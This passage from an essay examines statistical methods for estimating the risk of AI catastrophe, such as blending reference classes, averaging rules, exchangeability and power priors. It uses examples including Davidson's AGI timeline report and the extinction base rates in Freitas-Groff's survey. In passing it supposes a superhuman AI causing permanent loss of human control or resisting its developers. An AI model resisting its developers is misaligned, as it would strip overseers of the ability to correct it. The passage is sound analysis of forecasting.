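But the formula fails when the outcome has never happened. If no invention has ended humanity, a model that sets every rate to zero fits the record perfectly, however finely it divides the inventions. L is then 1, its logarithm is 0 and the score is 2k, so the formula always selects a single class containing every invention, whatever AI is like. It also can't be used to choose between inventions and species as the reference class, because it only compares models of the same data, and these are different data sets.

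In reference-class tennis, Anna and Ben also break two conditions that such formulas need to work. They design their models, here reference classes, after seeing the data, and they consider too many without a positive reason for each. *Simplicity and the sub family problem for model selection* explains that the formulas can't correct for overfitting, the problem with the wiggly curve, if people do either.

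Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, prefers the simpler method of finding the features that make a difference to the outcome and using the cases that share all of them. His example is Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian heroin smuggler whose sentence depended on how much he had carried through a New York airport on seven earlier trips. The court estimated this from the amounts carried by other Nigerian smugglers caught at that airport. Shonubi also collected tolls on a bridge, but nobody thought this affected how much heroin he carried.

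The method works well if enough cases share all the relevant features. Franklin calls the problem "unsolved" when too few do and the wider classes give different estimates. In the Madeira case, Smith's doctor could only ask whether Smith's lungs or his birthplace mattered more. Anna and Ben likewise can only ask whether it matters more that AI is an invention or that it is intelligent.

### Many predictions and a single one

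Modern machine learning can do better than Cheng's method when there are many cases. Roth and Tolbert describe a hospital with two models that predict how likely each patient is to return within twelve weeks. Both models are right on average for every class of patient the hospital has checked, yet they often disagree about individuals, so the hospital apparently has to pick one arbitrarily.

Roth and Tolbert solve this by treating the patients on whom the models disagree as a new reference class. The hospital collects all the patients to whom model A gives a much higher probability than model B does, and checks how many of them came back. Suppose that A predicts 30% for this group on average, B predicts 10%, and 28% came back. B's predictions for the group are too low, so the hospital raises them. It does the same with patients to whom B gives the higher probability, and repeats the process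 until the models rarely disagree.

We can show that this process has to end. Let ε be the largest gap between predictions that the hospital is willing to ignore, and suppose that the gap is larger than ε for at least a share ε of the patients. At least half of those patients must have the same model giving the higher figure, so they form a class containing at least ε/2 of all patients. Within that class the models' average predictions differ by more than ε, so at least one average is more than ε/2 away from the true rate. Correcting it reduces that model's average squared error by at least

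$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\times\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^2=\frac{\varepsilon^3}{8}$$

The error can't fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop. Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 800 rounds and 34,000 patient records would be enough to bring two fairly good models within five percentage points of each other for 95% of patients. The corrections also make the models more accurate.

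The hospital still doesn't learn the true probability for any one patient. Roth and Tolbert illustrate this with a rodeo where only 10 of 1,000 spectators paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout, so the probability that he sneaked in could be 99%, 10% or 33%. (The figures happen to prove that he paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians would make eleven payers, but there were only ten, so one of them must have been both.)

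Forecasters can't reconcile probabilities of AI catastrophe this way. If one model gives a probability of 30% and another gives 1%, they disagree about a single case, and nobody knows its outcome. Forecasters could add AI to a list of thousands of ordinary questions and correct both models until they agree on 95% of the list, but AI might well be in the other 5%. Even if the models agreed about AI, Roth and Tolbert's guarantee holds only for new cases from the same population as the recorded ones, and Yudkowsky's objection was that superhuman AI doesn't come from the same population as anything on record.

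## Whether blending several classes removes the arbitrariness

If no reference class is clearly right, a forecaster can combine the base rates of several into one number, usually by averaging them. Blending is appealing because nobody has to defend one class against the others. Anna and Ben could each contribute a favourite class and accept the result. Critics could no longer call that result arbitrary if it didn't depend on further choices of the same kind.

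We can test this with three averages from Freitas-Groff's survey for human extinction within fifty years: 0.0054% from known threats, 3.94% from threatening inventions and 6.69% from more capable species. Their arithmetic mean is about 3.5%, and their geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is about 0.5%.

The known threats include asteroids, exploding stars, gamma-ray bursts and bioterrorism, and another forecaster might list these as four separate classes. Suppose for simplicity that each has the same rate, 0.0054%. The forecaster then averages six classes instead of three, and four of them have this low rate. Someone else might instead split the species class into large mammals, island birds and so on.

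| How the forecaster divides the classes | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Three classes | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Known threats split into four | 1.8% | 0.05% |
| Species split into four | 5.1% | 1.9% |

The highest figure in the table is about a hundred times the lowest, though all six come from the same information about AI.

A natural repair is to divide the original class's weight among the four parts it was split into. Freitas-Groff does something like this by giving less weight to largely redundant estimates. But the forecaster still has to decide how redundant they are. If asteroids and bioterrorism both just show how hard it is to kill everyone, they should share one weight. Bioterrorism might instead deserve its own, because terrorists, unlike asteroids, choose their targets.

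Blending replaces the choice of one class with three other choices: which classes to list, how much weight to give each, and which average to use. In Freitas-Groff's blend, the choice of average matters far more than the weights. The arithmetic mean of his five classes is 2.6% with equal weights and 3.75% with his weights. His geometric mean is 0.032%, less than a hundredth of his arithmetic mean.

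### Which average to use

The arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one of the estimates is right and the forecaster has no idea which. If a box holds three bent coins that land heads 10%, 20% and 90% of the time, a coin drawn at random has a 40% chance of landing heads, which is the arithmetic mean. In a similar case, one expert says 10%, another says 1%, and the listener doesn't know whom to trust. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends using the arithmetic mean there, which is 5.5%.

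It's less clear that reference classes are like the coins in the box. People usually blend them because none of them is right, not because one is right and we can't tell which.

The arithmetic mean also comes with a guarantee that doesn't require any class to be right. Let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let p̄ be the arithmetic mean of n estimates. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-x)^2=(\bar p-x)^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

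The left side is the average Brier score of a forecaster who picks one class at random. The first term on the right is the blend's score, and the last term can't be negative, so the blend never does worse than a random pick does on average. With our three estimates, though, this advantage is less than a thousandth of a point. Whatever happens, one of the three classes will also score better than the blend.

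The arithmetic mean has the weakness that very low estimates hardly affect it. If scientists discovered that the known threats were a hundred times less dangerous than they had thought, the arithmetic mean of our three classes would still be 3.5%, while the geometric mean would fall from 0.5% to 0.1%. This sensitivity seems to be an advantage of the geometric mean, because a very low estimate may reflect good evidence.

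But the geometric mean of probabilities has an awkward flaw. If we apply it to the chances of survival in the same three classes, it gives 96.4%. Together with the 0.5% for extinction, that makes 96.9%, so about 3% of the probability has gone missing. The solution is to average odds instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. The forecaster takes the geometric mean of the odds and converts it back to a probability:

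$$o=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n},\qquad p=\frac{o}{1+o}$$

For our three classes this gives 0.54% for extinction and 99.46% for survival.

The main theoretical argument for averaging odds is that the result is the same whether a forecaster updates on new evidence before or after averaging. Suppose we learn something three times as probable if AI will cause extinction as if it won't, which triples the odds. Tripling the odds for each class and then averaging them gives 1.6%, and so does averaging first and then tripling. With the arithmetic mean, updating first gives 9.6% and averaging first gives 9.9%.

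This argument assumes that the weights stay fixed. But evidence should also shift weight towards the classes that made it more probable. If the forecaster adjusts the weights this way, the arithmetic mean also gives the same answer in either order.

Forecasting also provides some evidence. Ville Satopää and colleagues compared ways of combining 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions, and averaging odds did better than averaging probabilities. But this result may not apply to blends of reference classes. Averaging odds usually gives a more extreme answer, which would help correct the forecasters' tendency to be too cautious. Each forecaster had also considered the whole question, whereas a base rate reflects only one comparison.

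The geometric mean can be dangerous to act on. Suppose one engineer gives a dam a 10% chance of failing this year and another gives it one in ten billion. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about one in 300,000. People living below the dam would be unwise to rely on the lower figure unless they had good reason to trust the second engineer.

In the extreme case, a single estimate of zero makes the whole geometric mean zero. Freitas-Groff has this problem because introduced herbivores had no effect on the extinction of island birds. He replaces each zero with the next lowest estimate, which is sensible, but the result then depends on what else is in the class. (His geometric means also contain at least one error. The figure for current AI systems is 0.139%, although the highest estimate in that class is 0.104%, and no average can be higher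 than everything it averages.)

We also have to choose an average within each class, because the three figures in our example are arithmetic means. If we use Freitas-Groff's geometric means for the three classes and take the geometric mean of those, the answer is 0.08% instead of 0.5%.

I think the arithmetic mean suits rival hypotheses, one of which is true, and the mean of odds suits experts who have each weighed all the evidence.

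 Reference classes are neither, so the arguments don't settle which average to use for them.

### Hájek's objection to weights

Hájek's objection to blending concerns the weights. If nothing restricts them, forecasters can choose weights that give the answer they already believed. A forecaster who wants an answer of 1% can put 85% of the weight on known threats and 15% on species, and one who wants 5% can put 25% on known threats and 75% on species.

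Now suppose that something does restrict the weights, such as a record of how well each class has predicted the outcomes of cases like AI. Someone then has to decide which cases are like AI, and that is the reference class problem again. Averaging several such records doesn't help, because those records would need weights of their own. (Resemblance to AI could set the weights instead, but someone would have to choose which resemblances count.)

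An insurer can escape this regress by trying different weights on past customers and keeping the ones that best predict new claims, but only because it has many customers. Roth and Tolbert's point about individual cases seems to apply to weights as well as classes.

Defenders of blending can reply that weights can be reasonable without a formula. Jurors have no formula for weighing three witnesses, but they can still give a reason to doubt one of them, such as that he was drunk. Someone who thinks Freitas-Groff gives too much weight to species can likewise explain why, and can use his spreadsheet to see how much a different weight would change the result. Nobody could do that with Hubinger's 10%, because he didn't show how he reached it.

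A forecaster can also report a range instead of a single figure. Suppose people agree that each of our three classes deserves between 10% and 60% of the weight. The arithmetic mean then lies between 1.9% and 5.2%, and the mean of odds between 0.08% and 2.9%. The limits are judgements too, but people can agree on them while disagreeing about the exact weights. Freitas-Groff gives a similar answer to the complaint about reference-class tennis, which he calls "informative but not all that damning". He thinks some classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread of their base rates helps show what a reasonable estimate looks like.

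Whatever the weights, an average lies between the lowest and highest numbers that go into it, so no blend of these three estimates can be above 6.69% or below 0.0054%. The blend therefore can't produce Hubinger's estimate of over 10%, or an estimate of one in a million.

### Davidson's blend for AI timelines

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson used several reference classes to estimate how likely it is that someone will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2036. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He did not use the classes to estimate how dangerous AGI would be.

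Tom Davidson treats each year of AI research since 1956 as a trial that might have produced AGI. After 64 failures by 2020, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of success by 2036. But the rule also assumes a 50% chance of success in the first year, which implies a 91% chance within the first ten years. That is absurd for such an ambitious project.

Davidson therefore starts with a lower chance of success in the first year, 1/N. In the simplest version of his model, the chance of AGI by 2036 works out as

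$$\frac{16}{N+79}$$

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. To find a better value, Davidson looks at four reference classes.

| Class | Chance of success in the first year | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 50 | Most |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat |
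| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100, or more strictly below 1 in 300 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least |

The conjectures have the best data, but Davidson doubts that proving one is much like building AGI. He considers all four arguments fairly weak and combines them by judgement, because he didn't find a precise formula for combining them useful. His range is 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and his best guess is 1 in 300. Under his forecasting formula, these give a 1.5% to 9% probability of AGI by 2036, with a best guess of about 4%.

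He then blends a second time, across versions that define a trial as a calendar year, an amount of research or an amount of computing power. The last two give higher probabilities because research and computing power were growing fast. His central estimate gives each version 30% of the weight and leaves 10% for the possibility that AGI can't be built. He adjusts these weights by how well each version fits the absence of AGI by 2020. A version that gave that outcome a 50% chance would double its weight relative to one that gave it 25%. The result is 8%, while less optimistic inputs give 1% and more optimistic ones give 18%.

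Davidson says the starting weights are "set using intuition". This is Hájek's regress in practice, because evidence adjusts the weights but doesn't supply the initial ones. The adjustment also relies on very little evidence, just that nobody had built AGI yet.

Davidson credits two of the report's academic reviewers, Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, with connecting the reference classes to how firmly a forecaster should hold the starting estimate. If the classes disagree, the forecaster should be less sure how hard AGI is to build and should lower the estimate more as years pass without success. For example, if the estimate starts at 1 in 100 a year and fifty years pass without success, a very confident forecaster might lower it only to 1 in 105, and a less confident one to 1 in 200. This makes good use of the disagreement between classes, which a simple average hides.

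The reviewers also suggested classes that Davidson hadn't used. One was made up of ancient ambitions that seemed almost impossible, such as immortality, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. Another was the time between the idea for a technology and its realisation, as with computers from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing. Davidson wasn't sure what figures these would give.

Hanson (2020), in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, begins by complaining that readers of many papers have to dig for assumptions scattered throughout, whereas an ideal mathematical paper puts its assumptions and conclusions in the opening pages. This matters for a blend of reference classes because people can openly debate the weights only if they can find them.

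One academic reviewer was also uncomfortable with using a single probability measure for this kind of uncertainty, because it doesn't show how much evidence supports a number. Davidson partly addresses this by considering several versions of the model, but once he averages them, the reader again sees only one number.

Davidson's estimate is also limited because it deliberately leaves out evidence about how close researchers are to AGI. In the calendar-year version with his best guess, the chance of developing AGI in 2021 is 1 in 364. Five more years without AGI would lower the annual chance to 1 in 369, however much AI improved. He offers the result as a prior that people should update with such evidence, and they need to update a blend of base rates for catastrophe in the same way.

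### Adding another class

The reviewers' suggestions show how easily reasonable people can extend a list of classes. Suppose someone adds the effect of humans on megafauna to our three extinction estimates as a separate class, with a rate of 50%. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean rises from 3.5% to 15%, and the mean of odds rises from 0.5% to 2%. The upper limit of 6.69% no longer holds, so a blend can now produce Hubinger's figure. Someone who thinks superhuman AI would be far more like humans than like other apes has a reason to count the megafauna again, even though the species class already includes them.

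A forecaster can therefore say that a particular set of classes, weights and averaging method gives 3.5%, and can show how much the figure changes when other people change the inputs. Saying that the risk of extinction is 3.5% on the outside view would misleadingly imply that anyone who consulted the past would find the same number. Blending also gives people who reject all three comparisons no reason to accept the average. Shendruk's objection to combining baseless numbers is correct if the classes provide no evidence about AI, so a defender of the blend still has to show that they provide some.

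## Exchangeability and similarity weights

A blend of base rates is useful only if the past cases in it are evidence about AI. Bruno de Finetti let people hold any coherent credences, but he also worked out that they must believe the old and new cases are exchangeable before they can learn about a new case by counting old ones.

### The judgement behind counting

Cases are exchangeable for a person who thinks the order of their outcomes makes no difference to their joint probability. Suppose a company tests three new drugs and one proves harmful. Someone who treats the drugs as exchangeable thinks the harmful one is equally likely to be the first, the second or the third. Writing 1 for a harmful drug and 0 for a safe one,

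$$P(1,0,0)=P(0,1,0)=P(0,0,1)$$

and the same holds for longer lists with any number of harmful drugs.

Exchangeable cases need not be independent. Someone who thinks the drugs are independent learns nothing about the third from the first two. With a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior on the rate of harm, the chance that the next drug is harmful starts at one half and falls to one in six after two safe ones. The three possible orders of one harmful and two safe drugs are still equally probable, at 1/16 each.

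De Finetti proved that if someone judges an endless series of such cases exchangeable, their probabilities are the same as if every case had one unknown rate θ of bad outcomes and they had a prior over θ. The probability of any particular sequence with k bad outcomes in n cases is then

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int_0^1 \theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\mu(\theta)$$

where μ is the prior, and only one μ fits the person's probabilities. Each outcome shifts credence towards the rates that made it more probable, which is how counting teaches the person something. If μ is a Beta distribution, the result is the estimate that Freitas-Groff used for inventions.

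The theorem doesn't require the world to contain a random process. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of coloured balls. The mix wasn't chosen at random, but a person who doesn't know it reasons as if it had been.

We can therefore test any reference class by asking whether swapping its members would change our probabilities. A forecaster who treats superhuman AI as exchangeable with dynamite must think that dynamite causing a permanent loss of human control while AI proves harmless is just as likely as the reverse, and hardly anyone thinks that. (For extinction, the forecaster has to imagine a separate trial for each invention, because nobody would be left to invent anything afterwards.) The critics are therefore right that we can't simply count AI as one more invention.

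The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought in his early work that people with no evidence about the order of cases should treat them as exchangeable. *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (Huttegger, 2016) explains that de Finetti disagreed and saw exchangeability as a personal judgement that requires some knowledge of the situation. De Finetti's view seems better here, since not knowing how AI differs from dynamite is a poor reason to treat the two as exchangeable.

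### Classes that inform each other

Cases can be informative about each other without being exchangeable. *Separate Exchangeability as Modeling Principle in Bayesian Nonparametrics* (2021) quotes de Finetti's 1938 remark that exchangeability is only a "limiting case" of analogy. His example was a pair of coins. If they look identical, we might treat all their tosses as exchangeable, and if they look completely different, we may learn nothing about one from tosses of the other. If they look almost alike, tosses of one should still influence what we expect of the other, but less directly.

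This is partial exchangeability, in which the order of outcomes doesn't matter within each type of case, but we can't swap outcomes between types. De Finetti's theorem extends to it. With M types, the probability of a particular set of outcomes is

$$\int \prod_{j=1}^{M}\theta_j^{k_j}(1-\theta_j)^{n_j-k_j}\,d\mu(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M)$$

Each type now has its own rate, and the prior μ describes how the rates are related. If μ makes all the rates equal, the model reduces to ordinary exchangeability. If μ makes them independent, learning about one type doesn't change our estimates of the other types' rates.

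For an intermediate case, suppose two coins come from the same mint, but we don't know which of two mints. At one mint, 80% of coins are fair and 20% land heads nine times in ten. At the other, the proportions are reversed. Before any tosses, each coin has a 70% chance of landing heads. We then toss the first coin ten times and get ten heads, so it is almost certainly biased, and its chance of heads rises to 90%. The second coin's chance rises only to 77%, because the coins probably come from the mint that makes mostly biased coins, but that mint makes some fair ones too. A million more heads from the first coin would leave that figure at about 77%, because all we can learn about the mint from those tosses is that it made one biased coin.

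Statisticians call this kind of model hierarchical, because the coins' rates themselves come from a source with unknown properties. *The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models* (Chen and Ibrahim, 2006) describes hierarchical models as the "gold standard" for combining information from several studies. Doctors can use a hierarchical model to compare hospitals, so that a small hospital's estimated success rate draws on the other hospitals' results.

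A hierarchical model also helps with Freitas-Groff's problem of whether to count nine categories of threatening inventions or 81 separate inventions. If the danger is much the same in every category, all 81 inventions are informative about a new category, but if it varies a great deal between categories, the forecaster has at most nine relevant observations. Because no invention has ended humanity, there is little evidence about how much the danger varies.

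The model also assumes that the new category is exchangeable with the old ones. Fortini and Petrone point out that this assumption can fail for hospitals. We can swap the hospitals' names without losing information if they all give the same treatment, but if their doses differ, we should expect similar results only from hospitals with similar doses. Someone who thinks a technology becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable will compare superhuman AI to a hospital giving a far higher dose than anyone has tried.

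De Finetti wrote that all our information about a type nobody has observed is indirect. This describes superhuman AI well. Evidence from other types is therefore weaker than direct evidence would be, and the prior connecting those types to superhuman AI determines how much weaker.

### Counting a case as a fraction

A simpler way to use imperfectly similar cases is to count each as less than one full case. *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity* (Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, 2009) starts with the example of Mary, a patient deciding whether to have an operation. Her doctor can tell her how often it has succeeded, but the earlier patients differed from her in age, weight and blood pressure, and had different surgeons. If the doctor counts only patients exactly like Mary, there may be none.

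They propose giving each past patient a similarity weight sᵢ. If xᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, Mary's probability of success is

$$\frac{\sum_i s_i x_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

Suppose eight of ten patients close to Mary's age did well, and twenty of forty much older patients did too. If each older patient has a weight of one quarter, the older group counts as ten patients with five successes. Mary's probability of doing well is then 13/20, or 65%, which is between the first group's 80% and the second group's 50%.

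An ordinary reference class is the special case where every weight is 0 or 1. Gilboa and colleagues use similarity weights to answer the complaint that some events are unique. They argue that every case is unique, if only because it has its own time and place. Even two tosses of a coin differ in details that we choose to ignore, so the difference between a coin toss and Mary's operation is one of degree. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't specify where on their spectrum a case becomes too dissimilar to count. The formula doesn't require a cutoff, because a slightly similar case gets a small weight.

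In *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005) justify the formula for three or more outcomes by deriving it mainly from two conditions. The order of the records shouldn't matter, and the probability from two sets of records combined should lie between the probabilities from each set alone. The second condition is natural in a case like Mary's. If two doctors who have treated different patients both think success is more likely than failure, Mary wouldn't expect them to change their minds after pooling their records.

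However, the formula has two properties that make it unsuitable for AI catastrophe. First, it gives an outcome that has never happened a probability of zero, however dissimilar the past cases are. Billot and colleagues find this acceptable for large databases, but it would mean that AI has no chance of causing a catastrophe because past inventions such as gunpowder and steam engines did not cause one. Second, only the relative sizes of the weights affect the result. If we decide that AI is a hundred times less like past inventions than we had thought, and divide every weight by 100, the probability stays the same.

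Gilboa and colleagues also note that the formula can't extrapolate a trend. If a bad outcome occurs in 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of cases at four rising levels of some feature, we might expect 50% at the fifth level, but no weighted average of these rates can exceed 40%. This would be a serious fault if danger rises with capability.

### The power prior

Medical statisticians have a method that keeps the fractional weights but adds a prior to fall back on. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, designed it for researchers who want to use an earlier trial without treating its patients as if they had been in the new one. They raise the likelihood of the earlier data, meaning the probability of those data at each possible value of θ, to a power w between 0 and 1:

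$$\pi(\theta \mid D_0,w)\;\propto\;L(\theta\mid D_0)^{w}\,\pi_0(\theta)$$

Here D₀ is the earlier data and π₀ is the prior before anyone sees them. The earlier data count fully at a weight of 1 and not at all at a weight of 0.

Ibrahim and Chen tried this weighting on two trials of the HIV drug AZT, an earlier one with 823 patients and a later one with 183 patients who had inherited clotting disorders. When each earlier patient counted about a quarter as much as a later one, the 95% interval for the drug's effect included the possibility of no effect. When each counted about half as much, the interval just excluded that possibility. The choice of weight could therefore change a doctor's conclusion, and Ibrahim and Chen advise researchers to report results for several weights.

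For outcomes that either happen or don't, the calculation is easy. Raising θᵏ(1−θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ to the power w multiplies both exponents by w, so each past case adds w to the count instead of 1. With a Beta(a, b) prior, the probability that the next case turns out badly is

$$\frac{wk+a}{wn+a+b}$$

### Analogy in inductive logic

Philosophers arrived at almost the same formula while trying to repair Carnap's inductive logic, his attempt to state rules for reasoning from past observations to future ones. In Carnap's mature system, the probability that the next observation has outcome i is

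$$\frac{n_i+\alpha_i}{n+\sum_j\alpha_j}$$

where nᵢ is the number of times that outcome has occurred in n observations and the α's play the part of a prior. The system assumes that the probability of an outcome depends only on how often that outcome has occurred and on the total number of observations. Similar outcomes therefore can't support each other. If a wheel of fortune keeps stopping at 17, we might suspect that it favours that side and expect more 16s and 18s, but Carnap's rule treats them no differently from a number on the far side.

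Brian Skyrms proposed averaging several of Carnap's rules, each with different α's. One rule might give higher probabilities to numbers on the left side of the wheel, and another to numbers on the right. A stop at 17 then gives more weight to the rule that favours its side, which makes 16 and 18 more probable too. Skyrms's method keeps exchangeability, so the influence of neighbouring numbers fades as spins accumulate and each number's own record becomes more reliable.

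Huttegger wanted an analogy that could last, and between types of case instead of between outcomes. His example is whether metals conduct electricity. If osmium and rhodium conduct, that is a reason to expect platinum to do so, since the three are chemically alike and probably conduct for the same reason. For a case of type 1, he lets each observation of type 2 count as β observations:

$$\frac{\alpha_i+r_i+\beta k_i}{\sum_j\alpha_j+R+\beta K}$$

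Here outcome i has occurred rᵢ times in R observations of type 1 and kᵢ times in K observations of type 2. He derives this rule from explicit assumptions, including a weakened form of partial exchangeability. (The fuller treatment is Huttegger (2019), in *Analogical Predictive Probabilities*.)

If superhuman AI is type 1 and past inventions are type 2, then R and rᵢ are zero, and the rule becomes the power prior's formula with β as the weight. Without a further assumption, the theorem needs at least three possible outcomes, such as extinction, permanent loss of control, and neither of these.

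This agreement makes the formula look less ad hoc, but it doesn't determine the weight. In Huttegger's system, β is positive when seeing an outcome in one type makes the same outcome sufficiently more probable in the other, so a person must already have some view about how analogous the two types are. Huttegger follows de Finetti in holding that people should use the rule if they accept its assumptions and otherwise have no reason to.

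### A hundred harmless inventions

Suppose a forecaster lists 100 past inventions, none of which caused a catastrophe, and weights them equally. The table shows the estimated probability that superhuman AI causes a catastrophe under two priors.

| Weight of each invention | Inventions count as | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 cases | 0.5% | 0.09% |
| 0.1 | 10 cases | 4.5% | 0.5% |
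| 0.01 | 1 case | 25% | 0.9% |
| 0 | 0 cases | 50% | 1% |

In the top row, the forecaster treats AI as an ordinary invention. In the bottom row, the forecaster agrees with the critics that nothing in the past resembles AI. The formula still gives an answer there, which is the prior's own mean, a/(a+b). The other rows are weighted averages of that starting figure and the observed frequency k/n:

$$\frac{wn}{wn+a+b}\cdot\frac{k}{n}\;+\;\frac{a+b}{wn+a+b}\cdot\frac{a}{a+b}$$

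As the similarity weight w falls, the estimate moves from the observed frequency towards the prior. Novelty therefore doesn't remove the probability or make it low. If earlier technologies caused no catastrophes, novelty can only raise the estimate. Someone who says that AI is unlike any earlier technology can't also cite the safety of earlier technologies to dismiss the danger.

The effect reverses if the past cases went badly. Suppose Ben replaces the inventions with 100 large species that met humans, 50 of which died out. With the Beta(0.1, 9.9) prior, weights of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0 give estimates of about 46%, 26%, 5% and 1%. Stressing how different AI is from a human hunter now lowers the estimate. Anna's and Ben's estimates start far apart because they use different records, but if they share a prior, the estimates become equal when both give their records zero weight.

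If they have different priors, discounting the past cases makes their estimates differ more. In the table, the two columns differ by a factor of about five when the inventions count in full and by a factor of 50 when they don't count at all. The firmness of the prior matters only when the past cases have some weight. Beta(0.01, 0.99) also starts at 1% but acts like one earlier case instead of ten, so a hundred inventions at full weight lower the estimate to 0.01%. At zero weight, the estimate stays at 1%, as it does with the firmer prior.

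So the prior largely determines the result for a sufficiently novel case. Medical statisticians usually intend the opposite. *From priors to performance* (2026), a review of methods for borrowing from past data, explains that the initial prior is typically vague because researchers expect the past data to supply the information. A vague prior does little harm if it is then updated on data from hundreds of similar patients. For superhuman AI, a vague prior of one half would become the answer, and that figure depends on how the forecaster divides the possibilities.

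Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that their objection now applies to the prior, which needs justifying just as a figure for AI does. A starting figure of 1% might come from an argument about how AI systems work, or from some broader class of events, but it can't come from the 100 inventions. The example does show that people who agree about the novelty of AI can still disagree enormously about the risk, and that they should be arguing about their priors.

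A forecaster need not give every invention the same weight. *The Power Prior*, a review by Ibrahim, Chen and colleagues, recommends giving each set of past data its own weight. A forecaster might give nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens a weight of 0.5 each, because people feared that they could end civilisation, and give the other 98 inventions 0.01 each. The 100 inventions together then count as just under two cases, and the estimate is about 17% with the first prior and 0.8% with the second.

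### Whether similarity is as arbitrary as class membership

Hájek's objection to the weights in a blend applies here too, because a forecaster can choose a convenient weight as easily as a convenient class. Gilboa and colleagues admit that the question "Which probability should we use?" may simply have become "Which similarity should we use?" Billot and colleagues add that their axioms don't help in choosing the similarity function, just as the axioms for credences don't help in choosing a prior.

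One advantage of weights over classes is that small disagreements have small effects. With the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, the estimate is 0.5% if the 100 inventions are included and 50% if they are left out. Two forecasters who give them weights of 0.1 and 0.2 get 4.5% and 2.4%. Weights limit the arbitrariness but don't remove it, because someone who wants a particular answer can still get any figure between 0.5% and 50% by choosing the right weight.

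Some philosophers doubt that any general formula can determine how strong an analogy is. John Norton argues that analogies get their justification from facts about their subject, not from their form. On his view, osmium is a good guide to platinum because of facts about metals. *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* responds with what it calls quasi-formal models, which it presents as broadly compatible with Norton's position. For AI, Norton's point fits Armstrong's advice to look for a shared mechanism. A weight of 0.1 for nuclear weapons means little until the forecaster explains which facts about nuclear weapons also hold for AI.

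### Learning the weights

When there are many outcomes, statisticians can let the data choose. Gilboa and colleagues describe each patient by features such as age and blood pressure, and let the similarity between two patients fall as the distance between their features grows:

$$s(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j v_j\,(x_j-x'_j)^2}\right)$$

Each number vⱼ sets how much feature j matters. The statistician predicts every past patient's result from all the others and picks the v's that give the smallest total squared error. If age helps to predict who recovers and height doesn't, age gets a large v and height a small one. No doctor has to say which features are important, but someone still has to choose the list of features and the shape of the function.

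This answers the objection for Mary, but it fails for inventions. If no invention has caused a catastrophe, the method correctly predicts zero for each of them, whatever the v's are. Every choice of weights then fits the data perfectly, so we can't use the data to choose between them.

A forecaster could learn the similarity weights from an outcome that some inventions have had and others haven't, such as a fatal accident in the first ten years, and then use them to estimate the probability of catastrophe. That would be better than guessing the weights if the same features affect both outcomes. But the features that make a factory machine likely to injure its operator probably have little to do with whether an AI would resist its developers.

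One can also estimate the power prior's weight, w, from data by treating it as unknown and comparing the old cases with the new ones. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) reviews versions that learn a separate weight for each earlier study. In *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, Shen and colleagues (2023) proved for a common family of models that, as data accumulate, the learned weight goes to zero if the old and new data differ at all, but doesn't converge to one even if they agree completely. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) similarly concludes that these methods can ignore the old data entirely but can never fully pool them with the new data.

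Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, argues that only the second of these behaviours is a fault. He derives the weight that gives the best predictions on average. For a single unknown rate and n past cases, it is approximately

$$w^*=\frac{1}{2nD+1},\qquad D=p_0\ln\frac{p_0}{p}+(1-p_0)\ln\frac{1-p_0}{1-p}$$

where p₀ is the rate in the old cases, p is the rate in the new ones, and D measures the gap between them. The number of cases that the past is worth, nw*, can never exceed 1/(2D). If the old rate was 30% and the new one is 50%, then 50 past cases are worth about five new ones and 1,000 past cases are worth about six. A weight that shrinks to zero as n grows is therefore correct, because the total stays put. Counting all 1,000 in full would make the excess prediction error about twenty times as large.

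This is a precise version of what happened with the two coins, and it supports the critics in one respect, since adding more inventions to the list soon stops being useful if AI is different from them. But the formula requires p, the new rate, so a forecaster would have to know how dangerous AI is to know how much the inventions should count. As a rough illustration, if catastrophe follows one in a thousand threatening inventions and the rate for systems like superhuman AI is 1%, the formula counts 100 past inventions as about 43 cases. If the rate for such systems is 10%, it counts them as about five.

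Reznik suggests estimating D from the differences among several earlier studies, and finds that an estimate within a factor of ten is usually good enough. This works if the new study differs from the earlier ones about as much as they differ from each other, which is again a judgement of exchangeability, but about studies instead of patients. His formula also minimises error over a long run of new observations, whereas the first superhuman AI will be a single case.

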